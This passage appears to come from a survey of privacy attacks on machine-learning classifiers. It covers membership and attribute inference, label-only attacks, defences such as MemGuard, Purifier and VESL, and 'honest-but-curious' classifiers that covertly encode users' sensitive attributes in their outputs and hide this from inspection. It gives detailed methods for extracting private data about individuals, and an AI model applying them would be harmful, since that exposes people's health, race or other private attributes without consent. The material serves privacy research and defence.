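| Model protected by MemGuard | Accuracy reported in 2019 | Accuracy of the best new attack | Accuracy from checking the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Texas hospital records | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

MemGuard had removed nearly all the information that the scores added to the label, which reduced attack accuracy by 12 percentage points on the first model and 5 on the second. But the 2019 figures of around 50% had come from attackers who ignored the information in the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a routine check. If an attack on the scores does much worse than this simple rule, the defence has probably only disrupted that particular attack.

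### Recovering confidence from labels

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that an attacker can recover much of the hidden confidence by sending altered copies of a record and watching when the label changes. It tends to take larger changes to alter a model's label for a training record than for a record it wasn't trained on.

The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions:

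confidence = σ(w·x + b)
distance to the boundary = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence) / ‖w‖

Here x is the record, w and b are the model's parameters, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The boundary is where the label switches from "yes" to "no". A record with a confidence of 0.98 is about twice as far from the boundary as one with 0.88, so measuring the distance gives the same information as reading the score. In neural networks the relationship is only approximate.

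For photographs, the attacker can shift or rotate the picture slightly and count how often the label stays the same, or search for the nearest picture that gets a different label. For records of yes-or-no entries, the attacker flips a few entries at random and repeats this many times. Against the hospital's readmission model, the attacker would submit thousands of slightly altered versions of Maria's record and count how many still came back as "high risk".

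The researchers ran the random-flipping attack, or a version with random noise for numerical entries, with and without MemGuard. Half the records they tested were members.

| Training data | Attack on scores, no defence | Attack on scores, MemGuard | Label-only attack, no defence | Label-only attack, MemGuard | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 72.1% |
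| Shopping records | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 67.1% |
| Texas hospital records | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 73.9% |
| Census records | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

MemGuard could not have changed the label-only results, since it keeps every label the same. On the census records, where the model overfitted least, the attacker learned no more from the altered copies than from the gap attack.

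These attacks used 10,000 queries per record. On images, about 2,500 queries were enough to match an attack that used the full confidence vector, and the researchers put the cost at about $0.25 per image. With fewer than 100 queries, an attacker could still beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points.

Li and Zhang published similar attacks based on distance to the boundary in 2021. When Yang, Wang and colleagues tested Purifier against a boundary attack on the face-recognition model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Some information therefore still leaked despite the label swapper, possibly because the swapper reliably recognised altered training photographs only when the alterations were very small.

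Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets, on which models overfit badly, and reported average accuracy, so their results do not show that a label-only service exposes most of its training records. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few members when the false positive rate has to be low, so an insurer would have trouble using them to produce a reliable list of names.

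Of the defences Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried, only strong regularisation and differentially private training consistently reduced the leak. Both change how the model is trained, and they made models considerably less accurate unless developers could start from a model already trained on other data.

### Added noise in 2025

Researchers have continued to develop defences that alter a model's output. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) treats output processing as one of the two main families of defence against model inversion.

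In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) defended models that flag security flaws in computer code by adding random noise to each model's raw scores and to its loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the correct answer. The system chooses the label before adding the noise, so the label does not change. At the highest noise level, the AUC of one attack fell from 0.995 to 0.62, compared with 0.78 under MemGuard.

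Liao and colleagues tested the defence against two attackers, both neural networks trained on the outputs of a shadow model. Neither worked from labels alone, although label-only attacks had been known for five years. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a service releasing only labels would need a different version of the defence. Repeated queries may also be a weakness, because an attacker can average the noise away if the system draws fresh noise each time. MemGuard avoids this problem by always giving the same answer to the same query.

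### What this does for attribute inference

Most of these tests measured membership inference. Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested Purifier against an attacker who used a gender classifier's scores to infer the race of the person in a photograph. With five possible answers, the attacker's accuracy fell from 31.1% to 20.9%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. But if one group was more common than the others, always naming that group would have scored above 20%, so it is unclear how much the attacker had learned from the scores before Purifier was applied.

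A defence that works well against membership inference may not work against attribute inference. Most of these defences try to make a model's answers for training records look like its answers for other records, which leaves in place patterns that hold for all patients.

Mehnaz and colleagues' 2022 label-only attribute attack is a harder test. Like the simple attack on confidence scores, it submits Maria's record with diabetes marked "yes" and then "no", but it compares only the labels. MemGuard and score replacement return the same two labels as the undefended model, so they cannot reduce the attack's success. Purifier's evaluation explicitly excluded attacks of this type. Purifier's label swapper might disrupt the attack for some training records, but it is not designed to change the labels of people outside the training data.

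Withholding the scores gives Maria some protection. If the two versions of her record score 0.62 and 0.55, the model returns "high risk" for both, and the insurer can't see the difference. In principle, the insurer could recover the difference by measuring how stable each label is, as in the membership attacks, but this would take many more queries. Even then, the difference might not improve on a guess from population statistics.

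Some services do not return confidence scores. The warfarin attack of 2014 used the predicted dose, and distorting that dose enough to conceal a patient's genotype would risk giving the patient the wrong amount of the drug.

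## Classifiers built to tell the provider more than the user agreed to, 2020 to 2022

Some providers round or distort their model's scores to prevent leaks, but others may want the leak. Suppose Maria's insurer gives its customers an activity-tracking app for their smartwatches. The app's classifier runs on the watch, so the recordings of her movements never leave it, and the insurer receives only four probabilities, for walking, running, sitting and sleeping. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) uses an app like this as an example. The insurer could train the classifier so that these numbers also indicate whether the wearer's body mass index is above some threshold.

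### Attributes that nobody trained the model to recognise

Neural networks often learn more than their task requires, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) call overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. Overlearning makes it easier to infer sensitive attributes. They trained networks on simple tasks, then trained a second model to infer a sensitive attribute from the internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its output. Some services run the first part of a network on the user's phone and send such a representation to the cloud to keep the input private.

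| What the network predicts | What the second model inferred | Accuracy | Always guessing the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people it was | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| The author's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 users wrote it | 38.5% | 6.9% |
| Whether a patient's mortality index is above zero | The patient's age group, out of nine | 32.5% | 16.0% |

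Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the face pictures. The second model did nearly as well (61% to 62%) when the gender network was trained on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov suspect that any set of visual features good enough to identify gender also helps identify race.

The researchers also tried to remove the sensitive attribute by training each network against a simulated attacker. For the tweets, this cut the accuracy of the age predictions from 76% to 58%, but the second model still identified the author 34% of the time. They see this as a problem for consent rules such as those in the EU's data protection law. A company must tell people what it will use their data for, but it cannot list everything its model has learned. They recommend that regulators instead control how companies use models.

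Overlearning can also expose people in the training data. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, studied face-recognition models, which have one output for each person they recognise. The researchers used an image generator to make versions of a stranger's photograph that differed only in, say, hair colour. A model tends to give a person a higher score when the hair colour in the picture matches theirs, so an outsider can infer that person's hair colour from the scores. The attack also worked for gender and racial appearance.

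The insurer in the smartwatch example sees much less than an internal representation. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that the output of an ordinary smile detector reveals little beyond what the label implies. An attacker using the raw score was right 79.6% of the time about whether the person's mouth was open, but guessing "open" for everyone who smiles is right about 78% of the time. The attacker was right about the person's sex 68.2% of the time, but about 67% of the people pictured were women. To learn much more from a single output, the provider has to train the classifier for that purpose.

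### Honesty and curiosity

An honest-but-curious party follows the rules but learns what it can. Malekzadeh and colleagues extend the term to classifiers and define two measures. F(x) is the classifier's output for a user's data x, and G is a secret program that the provider runs on that output.

honesty = Pr[the label given by F(x) is the true value of the agreed attribute]
curiosity = Pr[G(F(x)) is the true value of the hidden attribute]

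Honesty is the classifier's accuracy at its stated task, and curiosity is the accuracy of the provider's secret inference. The ordinary smile detector has an honesty of 92% and a curiosity of 68% when the inferred attribute is sex.

The user runs the classifier once and releases only its output. The provider chooses the training data and objective. The user may be able to inspect every parameter of the classifier, but doesn't know about G.

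If nobody can inspect the classifier, the provider can simply combine two. One returns 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and the other returns 1 or 0 for the hidden attribute. The service then releases

output = 0.8 × smile + 0.2 × hidden attribute

The model can output only 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. An output above 0.5 means "smiling", and each of the four values also reveals the hidden attribute. A user who could inspect the model would find a second classifier inside it, so Malekzadeh and colleagues concentrated on hiding the attribute in a single network of a standard design.

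### How the encoding works

Their first method uses the classifier's certainty to carry the hidden attribute. Entropy measures how uncertain an output is. For a yes-or-no prediction it is 0 bits at a probability of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. In training, the provider minimises a loss that depends on the hidden attribute:

without the attribute: loss = β_y × prediction error + β_s × entropy
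with the attribute: loss = β_y × prediction error − β_s × entropy

The weights β_y and β_s set the importance of honesty and curiosity in the loss. For people without the attribute, both terms push the output towards 0 or 1. For people with it, the curiosity term pushes the output towards 0.5, while the honesty term keeps it on the correct side of 0.5. If β_y is two-thirds and β_s is one-third, the loss for a smiling person with the attribute is lowest at an output of about 0.90. For a smiling person without it, the loss is lowest at 1, though a real network's output will usually fall slightly short.

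The table shows how a provider could read such outputs. The numbers are invented.

| Probability of smiling | Label | Entropy | Hidden attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Smiling | 0.19 bits | No |
| 0.90 | Smiling | 0.47 bits | Yes |
| 0.10 | Not smiling | 0.47 bits | Yes |
| 0.03 | Not smiling | 0.19 bits | No |

The provider calculates the entropy of each output and infers "yes" if it is above 0.3 bits. The user sees a correct label with believable confidence, since ordinary smile detectors also return 0.90 for some faces and 0.97 for others.

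This method works only for yes-or-no attributes. For attributes with more values, the provider trains a small second network alongside the classifier. The second network receives only the classifier's output and tries to name the hidden attribute. The classifier's loss includes the second network's errors:

loss = β_x × entropy + β_y × error on the agreed attribute + β_s × error on the hidden attribute

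The classifier learns to encode the attribute in its output in whatever form the second network can decode. The provider then gives users the classifier and keeps the second network.

### Results with raw scores, probabilities and labels

The researchers used two collections of face photographs. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and UTKFace has 23,705 photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The first table gives results for smile detectors on CelebA. Raw scores are the numbers a network produces before it converts them into probabilities.

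| Hidden attribute | Ordinary detector, raw scores | Honest-but-curious, raw scores | Honest-but-curious, probabilities | Separate classifier trained for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 89.1% | 93.4% |
| Male | 68.2% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 72.4% | 77.3% |

When the smile detectors returned raw scores, the provider learned almost as much as it would have by running a separate classifier on the photograph. They still recognised smiles with 91.7% to 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary detector.

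Probabilities carry less information than raw scores because the conversion discards the scores' overall level. Adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2 and 5 give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 15. A provider that sees raw scores can hide information about a sensitive attribute in their overall level.

The difference was greater for attributes with more values. With a two-way age classifier, the provider could infer which of five racial groups a person belonged to 73% of the time from raw scores and 54% of the time from probabilities, compared with 45% from an ordinary classifier. Giving the hidden attribute more weight let the provider infer it more accurately from probabilities, but made the age predictions noticeably worse.

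Malekzadeh and colleagues did not test classifiers that return only a label, but their reasoning applies to these too. A correct label reveals nothing about an attribute independent of it, and a provider that used labels to send anything more would have to make some of them wrong. Labels still reveal information about correlated attributes. For example, a "smiling" label suggests that the person's mouth is open.

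### Whether a user could notice

An honest-but-curious classifier tends to produce higher-entropy outputs, which might alert a careful user. The provider can hide this by increasing β_x, the penalty on entropy. The next table is for a UTKFace classifier that sorts people into three age groups while encoding which of three racial groups they belong to.

| Classifier | What the user releases | Age correct | Race correct | Average entropy |
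|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw scores | 81.4% | 58.1% | 0.48 bits |
| Honest-but-curious | Raw scores | 81.3% | 83.0% | 0.63 bits |
| Same, with an entropy penalty | Raw scores | 81.6% | 81.4% | 0.28 bits |
| Honest-but-curious | Probabilities | 81.0% | 73.3% | 0.72 bits |
| With an entropy penalty and more weight on race | Probabilities | 80.6% | 70.3% | 0.33 bits |

With the penalty, the classifiers' outputs looked more certain than the ordinary classifier's and still revealed race far more often. Lower accuracy is not a reliable warning sign either, because learning a second attribute sometimes made the classifier slightly better at its agreed task.

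A suspicious user could try pruning, which sets a network's smallest parameters to zero. Removing up to half of them did little harm to the age predictions, but the hidden channel often survived. A user could also train a new network on private photographs to imitate the provider's, but this copied the hidden channel. One provider's smile detector revealed sex with 92.7% accuracy, and an imitation with layers half the size did so with 91.6% accuracy, although its training photographs had no labels for sex or smiling.

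These experiments show that the method works on faces. They don't show that any company uses it, and the paper reports no such case.

### Reconstructing the whole input

The provider in these experiments had to choose the hidden attribute before training. Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022), in *Vicious Classifiers*, removed this restriction by training the second network to rebuild the user's entire picture from the classifier's output. The classifier's loss combines its prediction error with the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures. Malekzadeh and Gündüz tested the attack, which they credit to a 2019 paper by Ziqi Yang and colleagues, on six image collections.

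The quality of the copies depended on how many numbers the user released. The researchers measured quality by structural similarity, which is 1 when the copy is identical to the original picture.

| Pictures | Raw scores released | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, with reconstruction | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.93 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.41 |
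| Small colour photographs (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 47.0% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
| Celebrity faces | 40 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 0.84 |

Ten scores were too few to reconstruct varied colour photographs. On a measure where 1 means a copy is no closer to the original than the collection's average picture is, the CIFAR-10 copies scored 1.01 and the copies of faces scored 1.29. Malekzadeh and Gündüz found that 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes were enough for a meaningful reconstruction of a face, which a provider could then examine for attributes it had not thought of during training.

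Releasing probabilities instead of raw scores made reconstruction harder when the classifier chose between many categories. It gave no protection when the classifier predicted separate yes-or-no attributes, because the provider could calculate each raw score exactly from its probability.

### What encryption and the user can do

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider run its classifier on data it cannot read, hiding the input and every intermediate step. If only the user can decrypt the output and never shares it, any sensitive attribute encoded in it stays hidden too. But a provider often needs the output, for instance to check a customer's age before opening an account, and then it also receives whatever the classifier has encoded there. *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures* (2019) raises a related concern about ordinary classifiers. It investigates whether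 a model owner who receives only encrypted inputs and limited information about the outputs can still recover the inputs from the amount of noise needed to change the predicted class.

Differentially private training does not address this threat because it protects the people in the training data, and the user may not be one of them.

The simplest precaution is to release only the label. Rounding is less reliable. The invented outputs of 0.90 and 0.97, for example, still differ when rounded to 0.9 and 1.0. Releasing only the ranking of the labels can also fail, because a provider can encode the sensitive attribute in the choice of second-ranked label. Users could add random noise to their outputs, but this also makes honest services less useful. Later methods calibrate the noise to give the person a query is about a mathematical guarantee.

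Another option is to remove the sensitive attribute before the classifier sees the data. *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences* (2018) describes a program that alters motion-sensor recordings on the user's device. The program reduced the accuracy of gender inference from 92.8% to 51.9%, close to guessing, while that of activity recognition fell from 93.7% to 90.9%. The user has to know which attribute to remove, and the program relies on a model supplied by the provider. A stronger attacker might also recover more. Song and Shmatikov extracted much more from supposedly cleaned representations than earlier tests did, partly because those tests used a weaker attack model.

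Most users could not run such checks themselves. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators send test records with known sensitive attributes to a service and see whether its outputs reveal them. A regulator would have to guess which attribute to test for, and the best labelled data usually belong to the companies under suspicion. Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose a test that needs only a few records labelled for the agreed task. It estimates how far a classifier is from the best solution to that task, on the assumption that training for a second goal keeps a classifier from reaching it. The test requires several rounds of training and a threshold for suspicion, and a badly trained classifier with no second goal could also fail it.

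## Whether the attacks beat guessing from statistics, 2021 to 2026

An outside attacker who queries an ordinary classifier did not control its training, so they can exploit only what it happens to have learned about the sensitive attribute. The attacker may also already know a good deal about the population. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers built stronger attacks of this kind and argued about whether they reveal anything an attacker could not have guessed from population statistics.

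### Trying every possible value

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) described two attacks that need only black-box access. As in the simple attack on confidence scores, the attacker knows the rest of the target's record, including the true outcome, and submits it once with each possible sensitive value. In the new attacks, the attacker also checks whether the model's labels match the true outcome.

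Suppose Maria's insurer knows that she was readmitted to hospital, and submits her record to the model twice, first with diabetes marked "yes" and then with it marked "no". The table gives three invented pairs of answers and the guess the insurer would make from each.

| Case | Answer with "yes" | Answer with "no" | Rule | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label is right | Readmitted, 0.62 | Not readmitted, 0.55 | Choose the value that gives the right label | Yes |
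| Both labels are right | Readmitted, 0.70 | Readmitted, 0.81 | Choose the value with the higher confidence | No |
| Both labels are wrong | Not readmitted, 0.58 | Not readmitted, 0.74 | Choose the value with the lower confidence | Yes |

The model should fit Maria's true record better than the false version because it saw the true one in training. When a model has only two labels, the three cases reduce to choosing the value that gives the true outcome the highest probability. In the last row, the model gives readmission a probability of 0.42 with "yes" and 0.26 with "no". With three or more labels, the cases can lead to a different guess from this rule.

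The other attack uses labels alone. The attacker goes through a long list of people and keeps those for whom exactly one value of the sensitive attribute gives the right label. The attacker assumes this value is true, trains a second model on these people to predict it from the rest of the record, and applies this second model to everyone on the list. This produces a guess about Maria even if the hospital's model returns the same label for both versions of her record. But the attacker needs nearly complete records for many people.

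The assumed values are often wrong. Mehnaz and colleagues tested the attack on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute was whether the person was married. Against a decision tree, the attacker collected records for 9,263 people, and the assumed value was right for 78% of them. Against a neural network trained on the General Social Survey, where the sensitive attribute was whether someone had watched an X-rated film, the assumed value was right for only 56%. Neither attack did much better than random guessing against that network.

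Against the Adult decision tree, the label-only attack inferred marital status correctly for 70% of people, compared with 52% for always guessing "single". The paper's counts by income show that the attack classified 99% of people earning more than $50,000 as married and almost everyone else as single. Applying that rule without querying the model would also have given the right answer for 70% of people. The attacker already knew everyone's income, so the model contributed only the information that high earners tend to be married.

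The attack relied almost entirely on income, which explains why hiding nine of the other attributes from the attacker barely reduced the attack's accuracy. This reliance also explains why the attack worked equally well on 10,000 people whose records had not been used in training.

### Imputation as the baseline

Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks with random guessing and with always naming the most common value. Neither of these makes any use of the rest of the target's record. Jayaraman and Evans set a harder test. They gave a rival attacker the same background knowledge but no access to the model. The rival holds complete records of other people and trains a neural network on them to predict the missing value t from the other fields:

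guess = the value t with the highest Pr[t | the rest of the record]

This is imputation, which survey researchers have studied since the 1970s as a way to fill gaps in their data. Jayaraman and Evans compared it with several attacks on two new datasets. One has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The other has about 1.7 million records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 data, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000. They trained each model on 50,000 records. The table gives the share of people for whom each method guessed correctly.

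| Method | Queries the model | Sex (census) | Race (census) | Sex (hospital) | Ethnicity (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | No | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | No | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | Yes | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Highest confidence in the true outcome | Yes | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' three cases | Yes | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
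| Highest confidence × imputation probability | Yes | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

In three of the four columns, no attack that relied on the model alone did better than always naming the most common value. The 6% figures for race come from attacks that ignore how common each race is and may have named the same uncommon race for nearly everyone. Only one attack beat imputation every time, by 1 to 5 percentage points, and that attack includes imputation.

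Jayaraman and Evans conclude that black-box attacks of this kind rarely reveal anything that imputation would not. Sex in the census data is an exception in their table. The two attacks based on confidence inferred it correctly for 63% of people without using imputation, compared with 59% for imputation itself.

### Attackers who know little about the population

In a second test, Jayaraman and Evans gave each attacker 10,000 training records with the sensitive value removed and asked for the 100 people most likely to have a particular minority value. They also varied how many complete records of other people the attacker had. The table gives the positive predictive value of each list. The black-box and white-box attackers combine what they learn from the model with imputation.

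| Target and attacker | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients (28% of records): imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Hispanic patients: black-box | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Hispanic patients: white-box | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Asian people in the census (6%): imputation | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Asian people in the census: black-box | 89% | 27% | 60% |
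| Asian people in the census: white-box | 87% | 85% | 73% |

An attacker with 5,000 known records gained almost nothing from the model. When the attacker had only 50, imputation was worse at identifying Hispanic patients in the hospital data than picking patients at random, while half the patients on the white-box attacker's list were Hispanic.

In the white-box attack, the attacker looks for neurons, the small units inside a network, whose activity reveals the attribute. The attacker marks everyone in the known records as Hispanic, runs the records through the model, and finds the ten neurons that respond most differently to patients who really are Hispanic and those whose ethnicity was changed. To score a target, the attacker fills in "Hispanic" and takes a weighted average of those ten neurons' activity.

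The white-box attack works with few known records because the hospital model was trained on 50,000. Its neurons reflect combinations of age, diagnosis, charges and ethnicity that the attacker lacks the data to discover. The attacker needs only enough examples to find the neurons related to ethnicity. A black-box attacker sees only the final probabilities, and ethnicity had little effect on these. On its own, the black-box attack was right 28% of the time, no better than chance.

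The model's black-box answers somewhat helped an attacker with little data. When Jayaraman and Evans multiplied the model's confidence by the imputation probability, the positive predictive value on the hospital data rose from 39% to 47% with 500 known records, and from 24% to 35% with 50.

White-box access also helped attackers whose records came from unrepresentative hospitals. With 5,000 records from the smallest hospitals, where only about a fifth of patients were Hispanic, imputation reached 44% and the white-box attack about 50%.

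The imputation results for small samples are an unreliable baseline. On the census data, imputation did much worse with 500 known records than with 50, so an attacker with 500 could have produced a better list by using only 50 of them. A simpler statistical method might have done better than a neural network on so few examples. The weak baseline probably exaggerates the benefit of white-box access, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the white-box attacker with 500 records reached 85%, far above either imputation figure.

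### Why private training did not help

Jayaraman and Evans then tried two defences. In one, they retrained the model without the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack found but imputation missed, about 39 in each run. About 23 of the 39 remained just as exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed.

The other defence was differentially private training with an epsilon of 1. On the census data, the model stayed as accurate as before, but the white-box attack became slightly more successful. With 50 known records, the positive predictive value of the neuron scores alone rose from 67% to 76%. The noise seems to have strengthened the link between some neurons and race, since the average correlation for the ten best neurons rose from 0.29 to 0.38. On the hospital data, the model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, and the attack's success did not clearly change.

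As with the private warfarin models of 2015, the attack still worked because it used patterns found across thousands of records, not any one patient's data. For the private hospital model, the neuron scores were correct for 49% of the people named from the training data and 48% of those named from outside it.

### Two meanings of a leak

The same attack on the private hospital model can count as almost harmless or as a serious leak, depending on the measure. The attacker's advantage by Yeom and colleagues' definition is 0.01, the difference between 49% and 48%. The attacker's gain over imputation from 50 known records is 0.22, the difference between positive predictive values of 46% and 24%.

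Those who accept only the 0.01 agree with McSherry that a model does not breach people's privacy by revealing what others could infer without their data. Francis and Wagner take this view and say the warfarin researchers misjudged their model's risk.

Jayaraman and Evans argue that any improvement in guesses about individuals is a privacy risk, and they credit the argument to Graham Cormode (2011). They accept that releasing a model adds no risk when the statistics are already public, so the two sides disagree only about cases where the attacker could not easily get the statistics elsewhere.

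A patient deciding whether to let the hospital use her record should look at the 0.01 figure, because refusing would not protect her from the rest. A hospital deciding whether to publish the model should look at the 0.22, because keeping the model private would prevent that gain. If it has to publish, it can reduce the risk only by limiting access to the model or what the model reveals.

### Targeting the most exposed groups

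In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) replied to the imputation challenge by arguing that an average over everybody hides groups on whom the attacks work well. They also argued that a real attacker seldom has records that match the training population, so imputation would do worse in practice than in Jayaraman and Evans's best case.

Their attacker finds the exposed groups without knowing anyone's sensitive value. Suppose the model predicts income, the secret is marital status and the group is nurses. The attacker submits each nurse's record as "married" and as "single" and keeps the nurses whose income the model predicts correctly both times. The attacker plots each remaining nurse's two confidence scores as a point, then fits one line through the points for high earners and another through those for low earners. If marital status makes no difference to the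 predictions, the two lines coincide. The more closely marriage and income are linked among nurses, the wider the angle between the lines tends to be. The attacker ranks occupations by this angle and attacks those with the widest angles.

The table shows results for attacks that guessed marital status (Adult and census) or sex (hospital). "Matching" imputation uses records from the same population as the training data, and "mismatched" imputation uses records from a different one.

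| People attacked | Confidence attack | Label-only attack | Matching imputation | Mismatched imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: everyone | 70.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Adult: top 10%, chosen by occupation | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| Adult: top 10%, chosen by four attributes | 86.7% | 86.8% | 77.9% | 68.7% |
| Census: everyone | 62.6% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Census: top 5%, chosen by state | 73.3% | 73.8% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
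| Hospital: everyone | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 51.6% |
| Hospital: top 10%, chosen by patient status | 62.8% | 69.7% | 66.8% | 49.0% |

Targeting clearly helps the attacker. When the attacker chose people in the Adult data by four attributes, both attacks beat even matching imputation by about 9 percentage points. The Adult results are the most realistic of the three because Kabir and colleagues used that dataset unchanged. For the census data, they chose records so that the link between marriage and income grew steadily from one state to the next, which gave the attacker unusually large differences to find.

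The ranking method's order agreed well with the true order of exposure on the census data but was almost exactly reversed on the hospital data. Kabir and colleagues count a reversed ranking as informative, but an attacker would need to know it was reversed to use it.

High accuracy in a narrow group should be compared with a baseline for that same group. In one small group of hospital patients, chosen by five attributes, both attacks identified every patient's sex correctly, while matching imputation was correct for 78%. If nearly all the patients in that group were the same sex, an attacker who knew this could have done about as well by guessing that sex every time.

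Whether the attacks beat imputation depends on how closely the attacker's records match the population. Kabir and colleagues varied the share of married people in the attacker's sample from 50% down to 10%, while the true share was about half. Imputation did worse than the attacks on the model when the sample's share was 10% or 20%, however large the sample, but did better when the share was close to the truth. An attacker could correct such a large error with published marriage statistics. Errors within particular occupations or towns would be harder to notice, and the study found that these also weakened imputation for some of the most exposed groups.

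One proposed defence is to drop records from the training data until the link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome is equally strong in every group. On the census data, this cut the confidence attack's accuracy in the most exposed state from 73.8% to 62.9%.

### People who resemble their neighbours

In *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (2026), Kabir, Sultana and colleagues studied individuals rather than groups. For each person in the training data, they found neighbours, who had the same outcome and similar values for the other attributes. They predicted that an attacker would guess the person's sensitive value correctly if it was more common among the neighbours than in the data as a whole. For 98% to 99% of people, this test, which does not use the model, correctly predicted whether the label-only attack would succeed. For the confidence attack,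 it was correct for 88% to 97%.

If Maria is diabetic, the insurer will probably guess correctly when most patients like her are too, but incorrectly when she is the only diabetic among otherwise similar patients. By contrast, the 2011 attack on recommender systems worked best on people with unusual tastes.

To check that the neighbours were the cause, the researchers picked 100 people from the census data. For each person, they altered the neighbourhood so that half the neighbours were married and half were single, then trained a new model. The confidence attack guessed 51 of the 100 correctly and the label-only attack 49, about what random guessing would achieve. With the neighbours evenly split, the person's own record gave the attacker no measurable help. A sample of 100 could miss a small effect, but the result suggests that these attacks are a form of imputation carried out through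 the model.

Kabir and colleagues used the test to design a defence called VESL. It has four steps:

1. For each sensitive value, such as "married", it divides the training records into exposed and unexposed ones.
2. It builds five training sets, each with equal numbers of both, repeating records from the smaller group where necessary.
3. It trains a model on each set and averages the five models into one.
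4. It repeats the process with five different random divisions of the data and lets the five resulting models vote on each answer.

A person's neighbours are scattered over several training sets, so no single model is trained on all of them. The table compares the results with imputation from mismatched records.

| | Census | Adult | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
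| Confidence attack, no defence | 66.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Label-only attack, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Confidence attack, with VESL | 37.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| Label-only attack, with VESL | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Model's own accuracy, no defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Model's own accuracy, with VESL | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

With VESL, every attack did worse than imputation. But the 35.1% accuracy on the census data looks safer than it is, because, as Kabir and colleagues point out, an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 64.9% of the time. They note that this is still slightly below imputation.

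The attacks also had little advantage for VESL to remove. Without the defence, they beat imputation by at most 4.3 percentage points, and on the hospital data the confidence attack did not beat it at all. VESL lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 5.4 points. Models trained without the sensitive attribute performed about as well as those protected by VESL, so a provider that can do without the attribute could more simply leave it out. The attacks could then no longer vary the attribute in their queries, though an attacker might still infer it from related attributes. Kabir and colleagues reply that providers cannot always leave the attribute out.

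### Better measures of attribute risk

The choice of baseline has also changed conclusions about official statistics. In 2021, John Abowd argued that the published tables of the 2010 US census were highly vulnerable because an attacker could use them to infer people's race and ethnicity. Francis showed in 2022 that anyone could do better by guessing that each person belonged to the majority group in their census block. In its revised analysis of 2023, the Census Bureau excluded everyone who did belong to their block's majority and found that an attacker could still infer the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% precision.

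Francis and Wagner's 2025 proposal is meant to catch cases like this. They designed it for anonymised datasets, but a tester could apply the same calculation to a model's answers. The attacker may decline to guess, and the measure takes account of both precision P, the share of guesses that are right, and R, the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a guess. With the paper's suggested settings, and for any R above 1 in 10,000, the score is

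score = P × [1 − (log₁₀ R / log₁₀ 0.0001)³]

The baseline is the best prediction that any statistical method can make from the original data with the target's record removed. It receives a score in the same way, and the loss of anonymity is

loss = (attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

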